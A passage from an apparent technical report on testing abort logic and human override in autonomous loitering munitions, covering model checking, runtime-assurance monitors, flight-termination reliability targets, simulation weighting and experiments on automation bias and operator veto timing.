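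| Committed | Flies at the object | Aborting, on any ground for aborting or on the operator's command |
| Aborting | Pulls out and climbs | Safe, at a set height with the warhead disarmed |
| Safe | Circles without a target | Search, on a new command |

An attack that nothing interrupts ends in a strike. With the states fixed, engineers can write requirements that a computer can check, such as these:

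- One-second rule: if the tracker loses the target before the abort deadline, the munition leaves the attack within one second.
- No-resumption rule: once an abort begins, the munition reaches the safe state before it does anything else.

In temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events, the two rules become

G((committed ∧ lost ∧ *t* < *d*) → F≤1 aborting)

G(aborting → (aborting W safe))

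Here *t* is the current time and *d* the abort deadline. G means "at every moment", F≤1 means "at some moment within the next second", and *x* W *y* means that *x* stays true unless and until *y* becomes true.

A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state and follows every possible step until it has visited every combination the machine can reach. If some path breaks a rule, the program prints that path. Suppose the model has the five states, seven yes-or-no signals (six grounds for aborting and the operator's command), a reaction timer with 11 settings, and a countdown of 300 steps to the deadline. That gives 5 × 2⁷ × 11 × 300, or about 2.1 million combinations, which an ordinary computer can search in minutes. Each extra yes-or-no signal doubles the total, and twenty more would bring it to about 2 trillion, so engineers simplify the model, for example by replacing the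 exact position with "inside" or "outside" the area.

The software update that lets a munition go straight from aborting back to committed once a bystander has left violates the no-resumption rule. The model checker would reject it and print the path that breaks the rule. Flight tests would catch the error only if somebody thought to make the bystander leave at the right moment.

Model checking also exposes badly written requirements, such as the one-second rule. A munition flying at 50 metres a second needs 100 metres to pull out, so its abort deadline falls two seconds before impact. If the tracker loses the target 0.3 seconds before that deadline, the munition can obey the rule by reacting as late as 1.3 seconds before impact, but it then has only 65 metres left and hits the object. Engineers would discover this when they used the model checker to test whether a strike can ever follow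 a loss reported before the deadline. They can shorten the permitted reaction time, which narrows the gap, or state that the rule protects only against losses at least one second before the deadline.

### Why the proof can hold while the weapon fails

A successful check covers every order of events in the model, including orders no tester would have imagined. No number of test flights can do that. But the result applies only to the model, so engineers still have to show that the munition's program behaves like the model, either by generating the code from the model or by checking the code separately. They also have to show that the processor runs the code in the time the model allows.

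The larger gap is in the signals, because "lost" in the one-second rule means that the tracker has reported a loss. If the tracker shifts from a tank to the tractor next to it, it reports no loss, so the rule's condition is never met and the munition complies without taking any action.

Let *m* be the probability that the tracker fails to report a real loss in time, and *f* the probability that the abort logic fails after a timely report. Then

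P(missed abort, given a real loss) = *m* + (1 − *m*) × *f*

With *m* at 10% and *f* at 1%, the munition misses 10.9% of these abort demands. Proving that *f* is zero would lower the figure to 10%. The proof is still worth having because it takes little effort and permanently removes one source of error, but almost all further trials should then measure *m*.

Researchers can also prove some properties of neural networks, for instance that no change below a given size in any pixel alters the label on a particular picture. This proves that the label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong, as when a network consistently labels a tractor "tank". To prove that the label is correct, researchers would need a mathematical definition of which arrangements of pixels are tractors, and they train networks because nobody can write one.

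### A simple monitor with the power to take over

Engineers use runtime assurance because they cannot prove the complex part of a system correct. They add a simple, verified monitor that can trigger a simple backup action, an arrangement often called the Simplex architecture. In the munition, the complex part is the learned detector and the guidance that follows it, and the backup action is to pull out and climb.

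Many times a second, the monitor checks whether the backup would still work if the complex part kept control until the next check. Suppose the munition needs 100 metres to pull out, the monitor runs every 0.1 seconds, the controls take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the distance measurement may be 15 metres off. The monitor then has to decide at

100 + 50 × (0.1 + 0.2) + 15 = 130 metres

from the target, or 2.6 seconds before impact instead of 2. Slower software or a worse position estimate pushes that point further back, to where the camera sees less.

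The rule is easy to state for an aircraft, since a pilot never has a good reason to fly past the last point of recovery, but a munition flies past that point in every successful attack. The munition's monitor therefore needs a list of conditions for letting the attack continue, such as a recent confirmation from the tracker, a position inside the area, time remaining and no abort command. It can check the time and the boundary with little code. It has no simple way to check that the object is a tank, and if it relies on the detector for that, it adds no protection against the detector's mistakes. A second sensor would help, provided that fog or darkness does not blind both.

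The guarantee is conditional on its assumptions, and engineers can turn that into an error bound. If the backup always works when the assumptions hold, then

P(monitor fails to protect) ≤ the sum of P(assumption *i* is false) over all assumptions

Suppose the distance error exceeds 15 metres in at most 1 approach in 1,000, the pull-out takes more than 100 metres in at most 1 in 500, and the switch to the backup fails at most once in 10,000. Adding these rates gives an upper bound of 0.31% of approaches in which at least one assumption fails. Unlike multiplying the rates, adding them is valid even when one cause makes several assumptions fail together. If each of the three figures is itself a 95% upper bound, the total holds with at least 85% confidence. The sum covers only the limits that the monitor checks, so it excludes attacks on the wrong object inside the area.

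### Needless and late recoveries in fighters

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 closely resembles abort logic and has years of flight testing behind it. Doby (2014), in *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives*, explains that the system compares the aircraft's position and velocity with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up. Here the monitor takes control from the pilot, at least for a few seconds.

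If the system reacts too early, it interrupts safe low flying, which the testers call a nuisance fly-up. If it reacts too late, the aircraft hits the ground. The developers ranked "do no harm" first, leaving the pilot free to carry out the mission second, and preventing collisions third. Putting collision prevention last makes sense because test pilots' trust depended partly on the absence of nuisances, and a pilot who distrusts such a system has a reason to switch it off.

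According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*, the final test flight of the collision avoidance system included low-level flying, to see whether the system would intervene without cause, and dives modelled on typical F-16 accidents, to see whether it would recover the aircraft. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the whole test series took 141 flight hours and produced about 1,600 automatic recoveries.

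Those figures give much better evidence about late recoveries than about needless ones. If all 1,600 recoveries had come in time, and had been independent and typical of real emergencies, the 95% upper bound on the rate of late ones would be about 0.19%. The rate of needless recoveries is measured against flying time, and even if none had occurred in all 141 hours, the bound would be about one per 47 hours. A squadron would notice a rate that high within days. A munition programme that stages hundreds of abort demands will have the same imbalance in its evidence unless it also flies many attacks that ought to continue.

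After 2010, engineers widened the protection while reducing the potential for nuisances. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* credits adjustments to the trajectory predictions, recovery manoeuvres, altitude buffers and pilot's interface. Better prediction helps with both errors. Suppose, for example, that an aircraft descends at 100 metres a second, and the predicted lowest point of its recovery has a standard error of 30 metres. A buffer of three standard errors is 90 metres. If engineers cut the error to 10 metres, a 30-metre buffer gives the same protection, and the system can wait 0.6 seconds longer for the pilot to pull up unaided.

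The comparison is too favorable to abort logic in one way, because farmers move around, unlike the hills on a map. A fighter pilot also suffers from both kinds of error, whereas a munition's missed aborts mainly harm people who have no say in its settings.

### Inducing faults on the bench

Proofs usually assume that the computer works and that messages arrive. In fault injection, testers break those assumptions and watch what the abort logic does. They connect the real flight computer to simulated sensors and controls, leave out the warhead, and repeat the same approach with a different fault each time.

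| Type of fault | Examples | Response the testers look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | A frozen picture, missing frames, a position that drifts by 50 metres | The software recognises old or inconsistent data and aborts if committed |
| Timing | A detector result half a second late, a clock that runs slow | The abort still begins before the deadline |
| Link | Lost, delayed or repeated messages | The munition follows its lost-link rule and never acts on an outdated command |
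| Software | A crashed program, a restart in mid-approach, a wrong value in memory | A separate monitor takes over and the munition ends in the safe state |

The frozen picture is probably the most instructive fault. The tank in it never moves, so the tracker reports a perfect lock and the score stays at 0.9 throughout the descent. The abort logic can detect this only if it checks when the camera took each picture.

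For each run, testers record when the fault began, when the software registered it, which states followed, when the pull-out started, and how much time remained before the deadline. The remaining time is more informative than a pass mark. If it shrinks steadily from 1.5 to 0.2 seconds as testers add delay, they can see where failure will begin before it happens. They also repeat the faults during attacks that should continue, to count false aborts.

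Judging whether the tests cover enough is harder than running them. Testing 12 faults at ten moments in each of five states takes 600 runs, and testing every pair of simultaneous faults adds another 3,300. Testers can also measure how much of the program the runs exercised, down to each branch and each condition in a decision. But full coverage of the existing code can't reveal missing code. If the software has no rule for a detector that abstains, it has no branch for that case, and the coverage measurement won't show the gap.

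Another check is to plant known errors in the program and count how many the tests find. If the tests find 45 of 50, their true detection rate for errors of that kind could be as low as about 80% at 95% confidence. Real errors may also be subtler than planted ones.

None of these percentages is a missed-abort rate, because a grid gives a fault that happens weekly the same weight as one that nobody has ever seen. The usual formula would turn 600 clean runs into an upper bound of 0.5% only if testers had drawn the faults at random in proportion to how often they occur in service. To derive a rate from a grid, analysts have to weight each fault by its frequency in service, and for a new weapon those frequencies are mostly guesses.

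### How flight termination systems meet a target of 0.999

When a test missile or rocket strays, range safety officers can end its flight by radio, usually by cutting its thrust or breaking it up. Some newer vehicles carry an autonomous unit that makes this decision on board. These systems resemble the human override and abort logic in munitions but, unlike them, have a public reliability figure.

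For commercial launches, the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required an analysis showing that each system met a "predicted reliability requirement of 0.999 at the 95 percent confidence level". The Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) sets the same target for military ranges, a statistically predicted reliability with a 95% lower confidence bound of at least 0.999, and points out that the best estimate must therefore be higher. This target is not universal, since the *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) from the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses commercial launches, sought comments on guidance for flight safety systems of reduced reliability.

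Demonstrating 0.999 by trials would take 2,995 terminations without a failure, so no one tests it that way. Both documents instead set the requirement for "predicted" reliability. The federal rule called for a statistically valid model that accounts for every component, for storage, transport and handling, and for the connections between the vehicle and the termination system. The FAA's *Guide to Reliability Analysis* covers the usual tools, including fault trees, which trace a failure back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. The ranges' standard goes further and treats the reliability requirement as met if the builder complies with the design rules, the component tests and the pre-flight checks.

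Redundancy does much of the work in such a prediction. Suppose a system has two identical, independent chains of receiver, battery and firing circuit, and either can end the flight. If each works 97% of the time, both fail in 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, of cases, and the pair exceeds 0.999. Showing 97% for a chain takes 99 clean tests instead of 2,995. But if a tenth of each chain's failures come from a cause that disables both, the pair fails in about

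0.003 + 0.027² ≈ 0.37%

of cases, almost four times the limit. This explains why the ranges insist on separate batteries, cables and connectors, and want duplicate parts placed far apart and, where feasible, mounted in different directions, so that one shock or fire does not disable both. They allow exceptions for small vehicles with little room, case by case. A loitering munition is a small vehicle.

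Component tests use added margin in place of trials. Testers typically shake a component at twice the strongest vibration expected in flight, for three times as long as in the acceptance test, and subject it to at least twice the expected acceleration. A part that survives this will very probably survive a normal flight. Stress tests give no such assurance for software, as Littlewood and Strigini pointed out, so the ranges have separate rules for how builders develop and independently assess safety software. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) also ties software requirements to how critical each item is. There is no equivalent overstress test for a learned detector.

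In the last checks before flight, technicians test receivers and other electronics within 180 days of launch. Within three days, they run the complete system on its flight batteries, with simulators in place of the explosive initiators, and within the last hour they test the radio link to a commanded system. If anyone unplugs a connector after the complete-system test, the technicians have to repeat it. Reloading an autonomous unit's software also requires a new end-to-end test, with exceptions only for late data such as winds. This rule is much stricter than Directive 3000.09's call for "appropriate" testing after a change. Troops who unpack a munition after years in a crate can't repeat such a programme, so the designers would have to build much of it into the munition's self-test.

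The range standard also handles bad input more carefully than most discussions of runtime assurance do. It requires an autonomous unit to have at least two independent tracking sources, and no single fault may produce an undetected false position. Dropouts may last no more than three seconds. A separate circuit that ends the flight if the unit's processors stop working can compensate for some weaknesses in the unit's hardware and software. These requirements don't address what a target is, because the unit bases its decisions on the vehicle's position and how it is flying.

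Fail-safe timers are the simplest example of the trade-off between missed and needless terminations. A receiver can end the flight by itself if it loses power or receives no valid signal for a set time. Builders may connect two receivers so that neither acts on such a loss while the other is working normally. Suppose each receiver wrongly registers a lost link in 1% of flights, independently of the other. Connecting them reduces needless terminations from about 2% of flights to 0.01%. But both must then register a real loss before either ends the flight, so if each independently misses 1% of real losses, the share missed rises from 0.01% to about 2%. The standard forbids the fail-safe to block a commanded termination.

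The ranges set a numerical limit on the chance that termination fails when needed, and they ask the vehicle's owner to formally accept the risk of a needless termination that endangers nobody. Weapon programmes could copy this division by setting a fixed upper bound on missed aborts and having a commander formally accept the risk of needless ones. The safe state would be harder to copy. A range evacuates the ground below, so falling inside the boundary is a safe outcome for a vehicle, but a munition over a village has no evacuated area to fall into. Automatic stops also caused problems in trials at sea.

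### Simulated attacks

Simulation can serve two purposes that are easy to confuse. Testers who search for failures let an algorithm vary the light, the angle and the movement of bystanders until the abort logic breaks. If 400 of 1,000 runs end in a missed abort, the search has worked well, and the 40% says nothing about how often the weapon would fail in use. Estimating a rate requires drawing conditions as often as they occur, or weighting the results, as with staged trials. If *p*(*x*) is how often condition *x* occurs in use and *q*(*x*) how often testers simulate it, each failure counts with the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

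estimated rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*), summed over the runs that failed

In the earlier example with fog in 5% of missions, all three safeguards failed together in 4% of foggy missions and almost never in clear weather. Testers who simulate fog in half of 10,000 runs would see about 200 joint failures. Weighting each failure by 0.05/0.5, or one tenth, gives 20 in 10,000, the correct rate of 0.2%. Simulating fog in 5% of runs would produce only about 20 joint failures.

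The ranges use simulation in this second way for autonomous termination units. Before a mission, two separate organisations check the flight rules against normal trajectories and a series of failures, using either the software alone or the real unit with simulated signals. They also randomly vary the tracking and the vehicle's performance, looking for missed terminations and ones that should not happen.

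All such estimates depend on the simulator. Let δ be the probability that an attack goes wrong in reality although the simulator, given the same conditions, shows it going right. Every real failure either also appears in the simulator or belongs to δ, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + δ

Testers can estimate δ by flying live trials and then recreating each one in the simulator. If 100 representative pairs contain no such disagreement, the 95% upper bound on δ is 3%. A million simulated attacks without a failure then support a bound of about 3% on the real missed-abort rate, and the last 999,000 barely lower that bound. A bound of 1% takes 299 pairs without a disagreement, and 299 live trials without a failure would establish the same bound directly.

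Simulation can provide stronger evidence when testers compare measurements instead of outcomes. If the simulated pull-out height agrees with the measured one to within two metres on 50 varied flights, the physics gives good reason to trust the simulator between those conditions. Simulated images are harder to validate. A rendered tractor may look perfect to an engineer and still differ from a real one in some texture that the detector relies on, so testers have to check that the detector's scores and errors match scene by scene. Because detectors lose so much accuracy in new terrain, agreement over one landscape is weak evidence about another.

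Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, propose running a digital copy of an autonomous weapon through large numbers of generated situations. A person would set the ethical measures beforehand and choose among the results afterwards. Their example assumes a minimum classifier accuracy of 88% for the weapon. They did not build the simulator and instead drew 1,200 values from a distribution. The paper is about how to weight competing measures automatically, and the example adequately demonstrates the arithmetic. It provides no evidence that a weapon is safe to use, although readers could easily mistake the 88% figure for such evidence.

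The accuracy figure would be a poor requirement even if someone had measured it. If a tenth of all objects are targets, a detector that accepts nothing is 90% accurate. Another detector could find every target, accept 13% of the non-targets and be 88% accurate, but more than half of the objects it accepted would be non-targets. Akay and colleagues also assume a target precision of 85%, so about 15 of every 100 accepted objects would not be targets. Each would become an abort demand if the weapon attacked it, but the example contains no abort logic.

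The simulation is meant to rank two scenarios by how favourable they are for using the weapon, but the ranking depends on the weighting method. Two of the methods put the scenario that emphasises protecting friendly troops ahead, by 9.94 to 8.92 and by 9.5 to 9.0. The method that includes an expert's prior judgement reverses the order, with 4.77 against 9.86, which Akay and colleagues take as a sign that human judgement belongs in the process. More troublingly, a measure that hardly varies between situations receives little weight. They give the example of casualties that remain high in every scenario and should, by this reasoning, count for less. If a weapon missed half its abort demands in every scenario, its missed-abort rate would not vary and so would also receive little weight.

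Testers could make the proposal more useful by treating the detector's error rates as inputs. They would run the abort logic at false-alarm rates from, say, 0.1% to 10%, make the errors cluster in fog and unfamiliar terrain as they do in recorded data, and report the missed and false aborts at each setting. A commander could then check whether the detector's measured performance in the theatre falls within the range where the safeguards had worked.

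## Experiments on whether people can override in time

When the abort logic misses a wrong attack, only the operator can stop it. Model checkers cannot establish how operators behave, so the evidence must come from experiments with people. Most of these experiments test whether people reject a machine's bad advice, which is only part of what an operator must do to stop a weapon.

### Four conditions for a successful override

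An override succeeds only if the command link works and the operator notices a problem, judges correctly that the attack should stop, and acts before the abort deadline. The chance of success is a product:

P(override succeeds) = P(link works) × P(notices) × P(judges correctly) × P(acts in time)

Each probability after the first applies only to cases that met all the earlier conditions. If the probabilities were 0.90, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.85 (invented values), the link would work in 900 of 1,000 attacks that should stop. The operator would notice a problem in 720 of those, judge correctly in 648 and act in time in 551. The override would succeed about 55% of the time, even though each step succeeds in at least 80% of the cases that reach it.

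Perfecting a single step has a limited effect. If the operator noticed every problem, the success rate would rise only to 69%. For a 99% success rate, each of the four steps would have to work about 99.75% of the time.

A laboratory that shows operators recorded attacks and asks which attacks should be stopped measures only the operators' judgement. In this example, it would correctly report 90%, but using that figure as the override's success rate would overestimate the rate by 35 percentage points.

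### The seconds available

The hypothetical munition flies at 50 metres a second and needs 100 metres to pull out. Suppose the operator can tell a tractor from a tank once the camera is within 600 metres, 12 seconds before impact.

| Item | Seconds |
|---|---|
| From the moment the camera shows the mistake until impact | 12 |
| Delay before the picture reaches the operator's screen | −1 |
| Transmission of the abort command and the weapon's first response | −1 |
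| Pull-out manoeuvre | −2 |
| Left for noticing, deciding and pressing the button | 8 |

Response times vary a lot, so some operators may miss an eight-second window even if the typical operator needs only five. Suppose half of the operators who reach the right decision do so within five seconds and 85% within eight, which gives the 0.85 above. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, one more second of video delay lowers the share who act in time from 85% to 77%. If the tractor becomes recognisable only at 400 metres, the operator has four seconds and the share falls to 31%.

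If a farmer steps out of a barn four seconds before impact, the operator has no time to react, because the two delays and the pull-out take up all four seconds. Better training cannot help, but a faster link or a slower dive might. Otherwise, only the onboard abort logic could react in time, provided its sensor can detect the farmer.

Real crews have had about this much time. Operators of the Patriot air-defence missile had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*.

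### Deferring to a machine that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested for it with a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight greyscale images, each shown for 0.65 seconds and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot's introduction included a warning that it could make mistakes, and the instructions reminded participants that errors could kill children.

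When the robot disagreed with them, the 135 participants in the laboratory reversed their identification 58% of the time, and the 423 participants online did so 67% of the time. Hardly anyone changed their mind when it agreed. The robot's appearance made little difference. A talking humanoid swayed people in 68% of cases, and a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box did so in 65%.

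However, the participants had very little evidence of their own. They rated their initial confidence at about 55 out of 100, and those who kept their answers had been more confident than those who changed them. The experiment mainly shows what people do when they are unsure, so it applies better to an operator looking at a blurred shape in fog than to one with a clear view of a tractor.

Radiologists have better evidence because they can study the image themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, participants judged whether samples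 contained more dark or light cells, a task that people did well without help.

| Participants | Accuracy without wrong or contrary advice | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Holbrook and colleagues, laboratory | 72% | 54% |
| Holbrook and colleagues, online | 65% | 41% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 80% | 20% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82% | 46% |
| Participants judging cell samples | 96% | 65% |

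In the online drone experiment, participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss, even though some of the robot's random objections were justified. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a face-matching study, also reports a steep decline in accuracy whenever the AI was wrong. The effect therefore appears in quite different tasks, including ones that people can do well unaided.

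The largest experiment with a military theme found smaller effects. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer, which they did in 23% of cases. When the advice came from an algorithm, the predicted rate of changing was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. This suggests that people who know a little about AI trust it more than those who know nothing or a lot.

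These rates measure how often people changed their minds, for better or worse, not how often they were wrong. Many respondents also had good reason to take advice. In the untimed practice rounds, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, barely better than guessing.

### Do trained soldiers do better?

The same team repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, taken from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, cadets changed their answer to follow it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for age, sex, skill and background. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the roughly half in which the advice was correct,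 the unadjusted rates of following wrong advice were 3.9% for cadets and 9.0% for the public.

Even these figures understate how often people gave up a right answer, because the task had only two possible answers. If someone began with the wrong answer, wrong advice matched it and they had no reason to change. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%. If those shares roughly carry over, about 11% of the cadets who started with the right answer gave it up, compared with about 35% of the public. The gap is therefore probably wider than in the published percentages.

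Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice in 44% and 45% of rounds. The cadets' figure comes from 516 rounds. With five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, the 236 cadets would have had about 524 rounds with correct advice in total. The count therefore appears to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and agreed with the advice, and to treat keeping that answer as rejecting the advice. The true rejection rate is probably much lower.

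The cadets' result is encouraging, but it does not isolate the effect of military training because the two groups differed in other ways. The public sample came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also had more education in science and engineering. Because they are students, their result may not hold for weapon crews.

*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that participants relied on automatic cues to a reasonable degree and that fatigue did not worsen their detection with the cues. But the cues did not improve detection, and tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator who mistook a tractor for a target might therefore let the attack continue without checking again.

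The experiments from 2025 and 2026 confirm that wrong advice lowers accuracy, but the cadets' results suggest that the very high rates in Holbrook's samples do not apply to all military personnel.

### Waiting for a rare mistake

All these experiments asked participants for a decision in every round. The operator of a veto weapon gets no such prompt and may watch dozens of correct attacks before a wrong one. Psychologists call the resulting decline in attention the vigilance decrement. *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019) cites a simulated drone mission in which participants became worse at detecting threat warnings within 32 minutes. The hypothetical munition can search for longer than that, up to an hour.

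The more reliable the automation, the less likely its supervisor is to notice a problem and intervene effectively. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a review, calls this the automation conundrum. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people detected more of an automated system's failures when the system failed more often, although even then they did worse than people doing the task by hand. Other studies it cites found complacency in experts as well as novices.

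Programmes therefore cannot assume that an override's success rate with an old detector will hold with a better one. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 attacks should be stopped and operators stop 55% of them, leaving nine wrong strikes. A new detector halves the number of wrong attacks to ten, but the operators, who now see fewer mistakes, stop only 40% of them, leaving six. Wrong strikes fall by a third, even though the detector's mistakes fell by half.

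Supervising several weapons at once divides the operator's attention further. Suppose an operator checks video from four munitions in turn, for three seconds each, and a mistake appears on one of the videos at a random moment. If the operator has eight seconds to respond and needs four of them to decide and act, they must look at that video within four seconds of the mistake appearing. They would do so in only 58% of cases, even without any lapse of attention or error of judgement.

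In *A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations*, participants managed three simulated drones fairly well but found it harder to control more than six. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of 4 to 24 drones and asked which colour of drone had vanished. Adding two drones between clips made little difference, but adding eight or more made participants less accurate than they were with the same number of drones and no jump. If the pattern holds for weapons, launching a second salvo could weaken supervision just as the number of munitions to supervise increases.

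The number of robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the task. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023), one commander directed a hundred robots in field exercises and completed the missions, although the commander's estimated workload often exceeded the overload threshold. Commanding a swarm mostly means assigning tasks to groups, and a commander can do that well without noticing that one robot has picked the wrong building.

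*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports one of the few experiments with an actual veto. Participants supervised four simulated armed drones at different levels of automation. At the highest level, the computer armed and fired the weapons by itself when its preset rules allowed. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) says that a box on the screen announced each action up to 30 seconds ahead so that the operator could veto it. The 12 participants included students, reserve officer trainees and active-duty personnel.

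The veto design did best on several measures of performance, but it also led drones to destroy more friendly targets by mistake. Thirty seconds is almost four times the operator's share of the time budget above, so a short deadline probably doesn't fully explain these mistakes. The participants were also replanning routes and answering messages, and Cummings and Mitchell found signs of automation bias. Twelve people are too few to yield a usable error rate, but the pattern matters for acceptance tests because a programme that scores targets destroyed on time could choose the veto design without noticing that it destroys more friendly targets.

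### Missed vetoes and needless ones

An operator can make two kinds of error: letting a wrong attack proceed and vetoing a right one. Suppose again that 20 of 1,000 attacks should be stopped, and that an operator vetoes 90% of wrong attacks and 10% of right ones. The operator will make 18 justified vetoes and 98 needless ones. A commander who sees that about five in six vetoes were mistakes will probably press the operator to veto less often.

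The trade-off in the abort logic then applies to the operator too. In signal detection theory, the standard model of such decisions, an operator vetoes whenever an attack looks suspicious enough. If suspicion follows a bell curve of equal width for right and wrong attacks, an operator who cuts needless vetoes from 10% to 1% of right attacks lets 41% of wrong attacks go ahead, up from 10%.

Participants in Holbrook's experiments were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, so they tended to err towards not killing. A veto design may make operators err towards killing. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action. By that standard, letting a mistaken attack continue would seem more excusable than vetoing a justified one, because it requires no action. Approval designs avoid this bias because the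 strike doesn't happen if the operator does nothing.

An alert can also reduce unnecessary interventions, as Bogg and Birrell found in *How a Visual Alert Reduced Unnecessary Human Intervention in an Automated Vehicle*. They gave remote supervisors of driverless vehicles a timer for each stationary vehicle and an alert after ten seconds. A diving munition is never stationary, but a message such as "target reconfirmed one second ago" could serve the same purpose, if the reconfirmation is correct.

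### What warnings, explanations, training and pauses achieve

Warnings are easy to give, but they did little to improve decisions made with the machine's help. In the cell experiment, participants who were warned about AI errors still misjudged 32% of the cases where the AI's advice was wrong, compared with 35% for participants who weren't warned and 4% for people working alone. Participants carried the AI's mistake over into a later phase without it, but the warning helped more there. Those who had been warned misjudged 15% of the same kind of sample, compared with 24% for those who hadn't.

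Explanations can contain the same error as the advice, which makes it harder for people to tell when to override it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* describes an adviser for uncrewed vehicles that was wrong in 20% of trials and displayed the factors behind each choice. When it overlooked a factor, the display left out that factor's symbol and gave a wrong score. An attentive user could notice the missing symbol, but a hurried one would see a clear graph supporting the wrong vehicle. Kahn and colleagues, citing a review of the field, report that designs that make people check the output for themselves work best, and that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

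More information can also distract operators. In the 2005 drone experiment, participants did worst with a display that predicted when they would become overloaded and suggested ways to reduce their workload. They tried to perfect the whole schedule instead of dealing with what came next, and became overwhelmed.

Information about reliability helps people who know how to use it. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Among the matched public, the rates were almost the same, at 11.7% and 11.4%. A live confidence score is riskier than a description of past tests, because if a detector mistakes a tractor for a target with a score of 0.9, the operator sees that score and is less likely to doubt the detection.

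Experience and training appear to have the largest effects, although none of these experiments assigned either at random. When given wrong suggestions, very experienced radiologists were right 46% of the time and inexperienced ones 20%. The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did.

The face-matching study cites preliminary evidence that asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer reduces overreliance. Holbrook's participants also decided first, but most of them still deferred to the machine. Deciding first probably protects against overreliance only if people trust the evidence behind their decision.

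Forced pauses make people think before they accept advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which interventions of this kind reduced overtrust, and suggest trying them in decisions about force. During a dive, however, a pause uses up the operator's time. In the earlier example, blocking the controls for three of the eight seconds reduces the share of operators who act in time from 85% to 50%. Even if the pause made their judgement perfect, operators would judge correctly and act in time in only 50% of cases, compared with about 77% (0.90 × 0.85) without it. Pauses should therefore come before commitment, when the munition can keep circling while the operator thinks.

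### How far the results apply to crews

Weapon crews could make more or fewer errors than people at laptops. Crews know their equipment, practise together and answer for their mistakes, all of which should make them more careful, but they may also be tired or under fire. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and call for tests with trained personnel.

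The machines in these experiments were also wrong far more often than a weapon that commanders would keep using. Half of the advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong, as were 30% of the mammogram suggestions after the first ten. Participants who see that many errors have more reason to be suspicious, so crews with a dependable weapon may notice an even smaller share of its mistakes. But researchers deliberately used ambiguous images in the drone task, which makes people more likely to defer to the machine than they would be with a clear view.

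Few studies measure a veto against a real deadline. In the aircraft task, the time limit applied only to the first identification, and no weapon was on its way while people weighed the advice. *Don't blame me* (2026) comes closer. Participants watched videos of drone flights and heard a signal when a critical situation arose. After ten seconds, they had up to seven more seconds to choose an action or reject all the options. But the signal removed the need to notice the problem, and the experiment focused on how responsible people felt afterwards.

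There is also good evidence that people correct machines. In the easier rounds, where the cadets could see the aircraft's features and check the advice against a guide, they followed wrong advice in only about one round in twelve. Even in Holbrook's laboratory, where participants had almost no information to judge by, they kept their answers in 42% of disagreements. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often questioned whether a machine could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. These self-reports are weaker evidence than observed behaviour, because people may defer without realising it.

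In the successful cases, operators had time and a source of information other than the machine's label. An operator who watches the munition's video has some independent information, since the picture is separate from the label. In fog the picture is poor too, so the operator has little besides the label. A second drone with a different view would probably improve the override more than another warning on the screen.

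### Certifying a control and measuring its success

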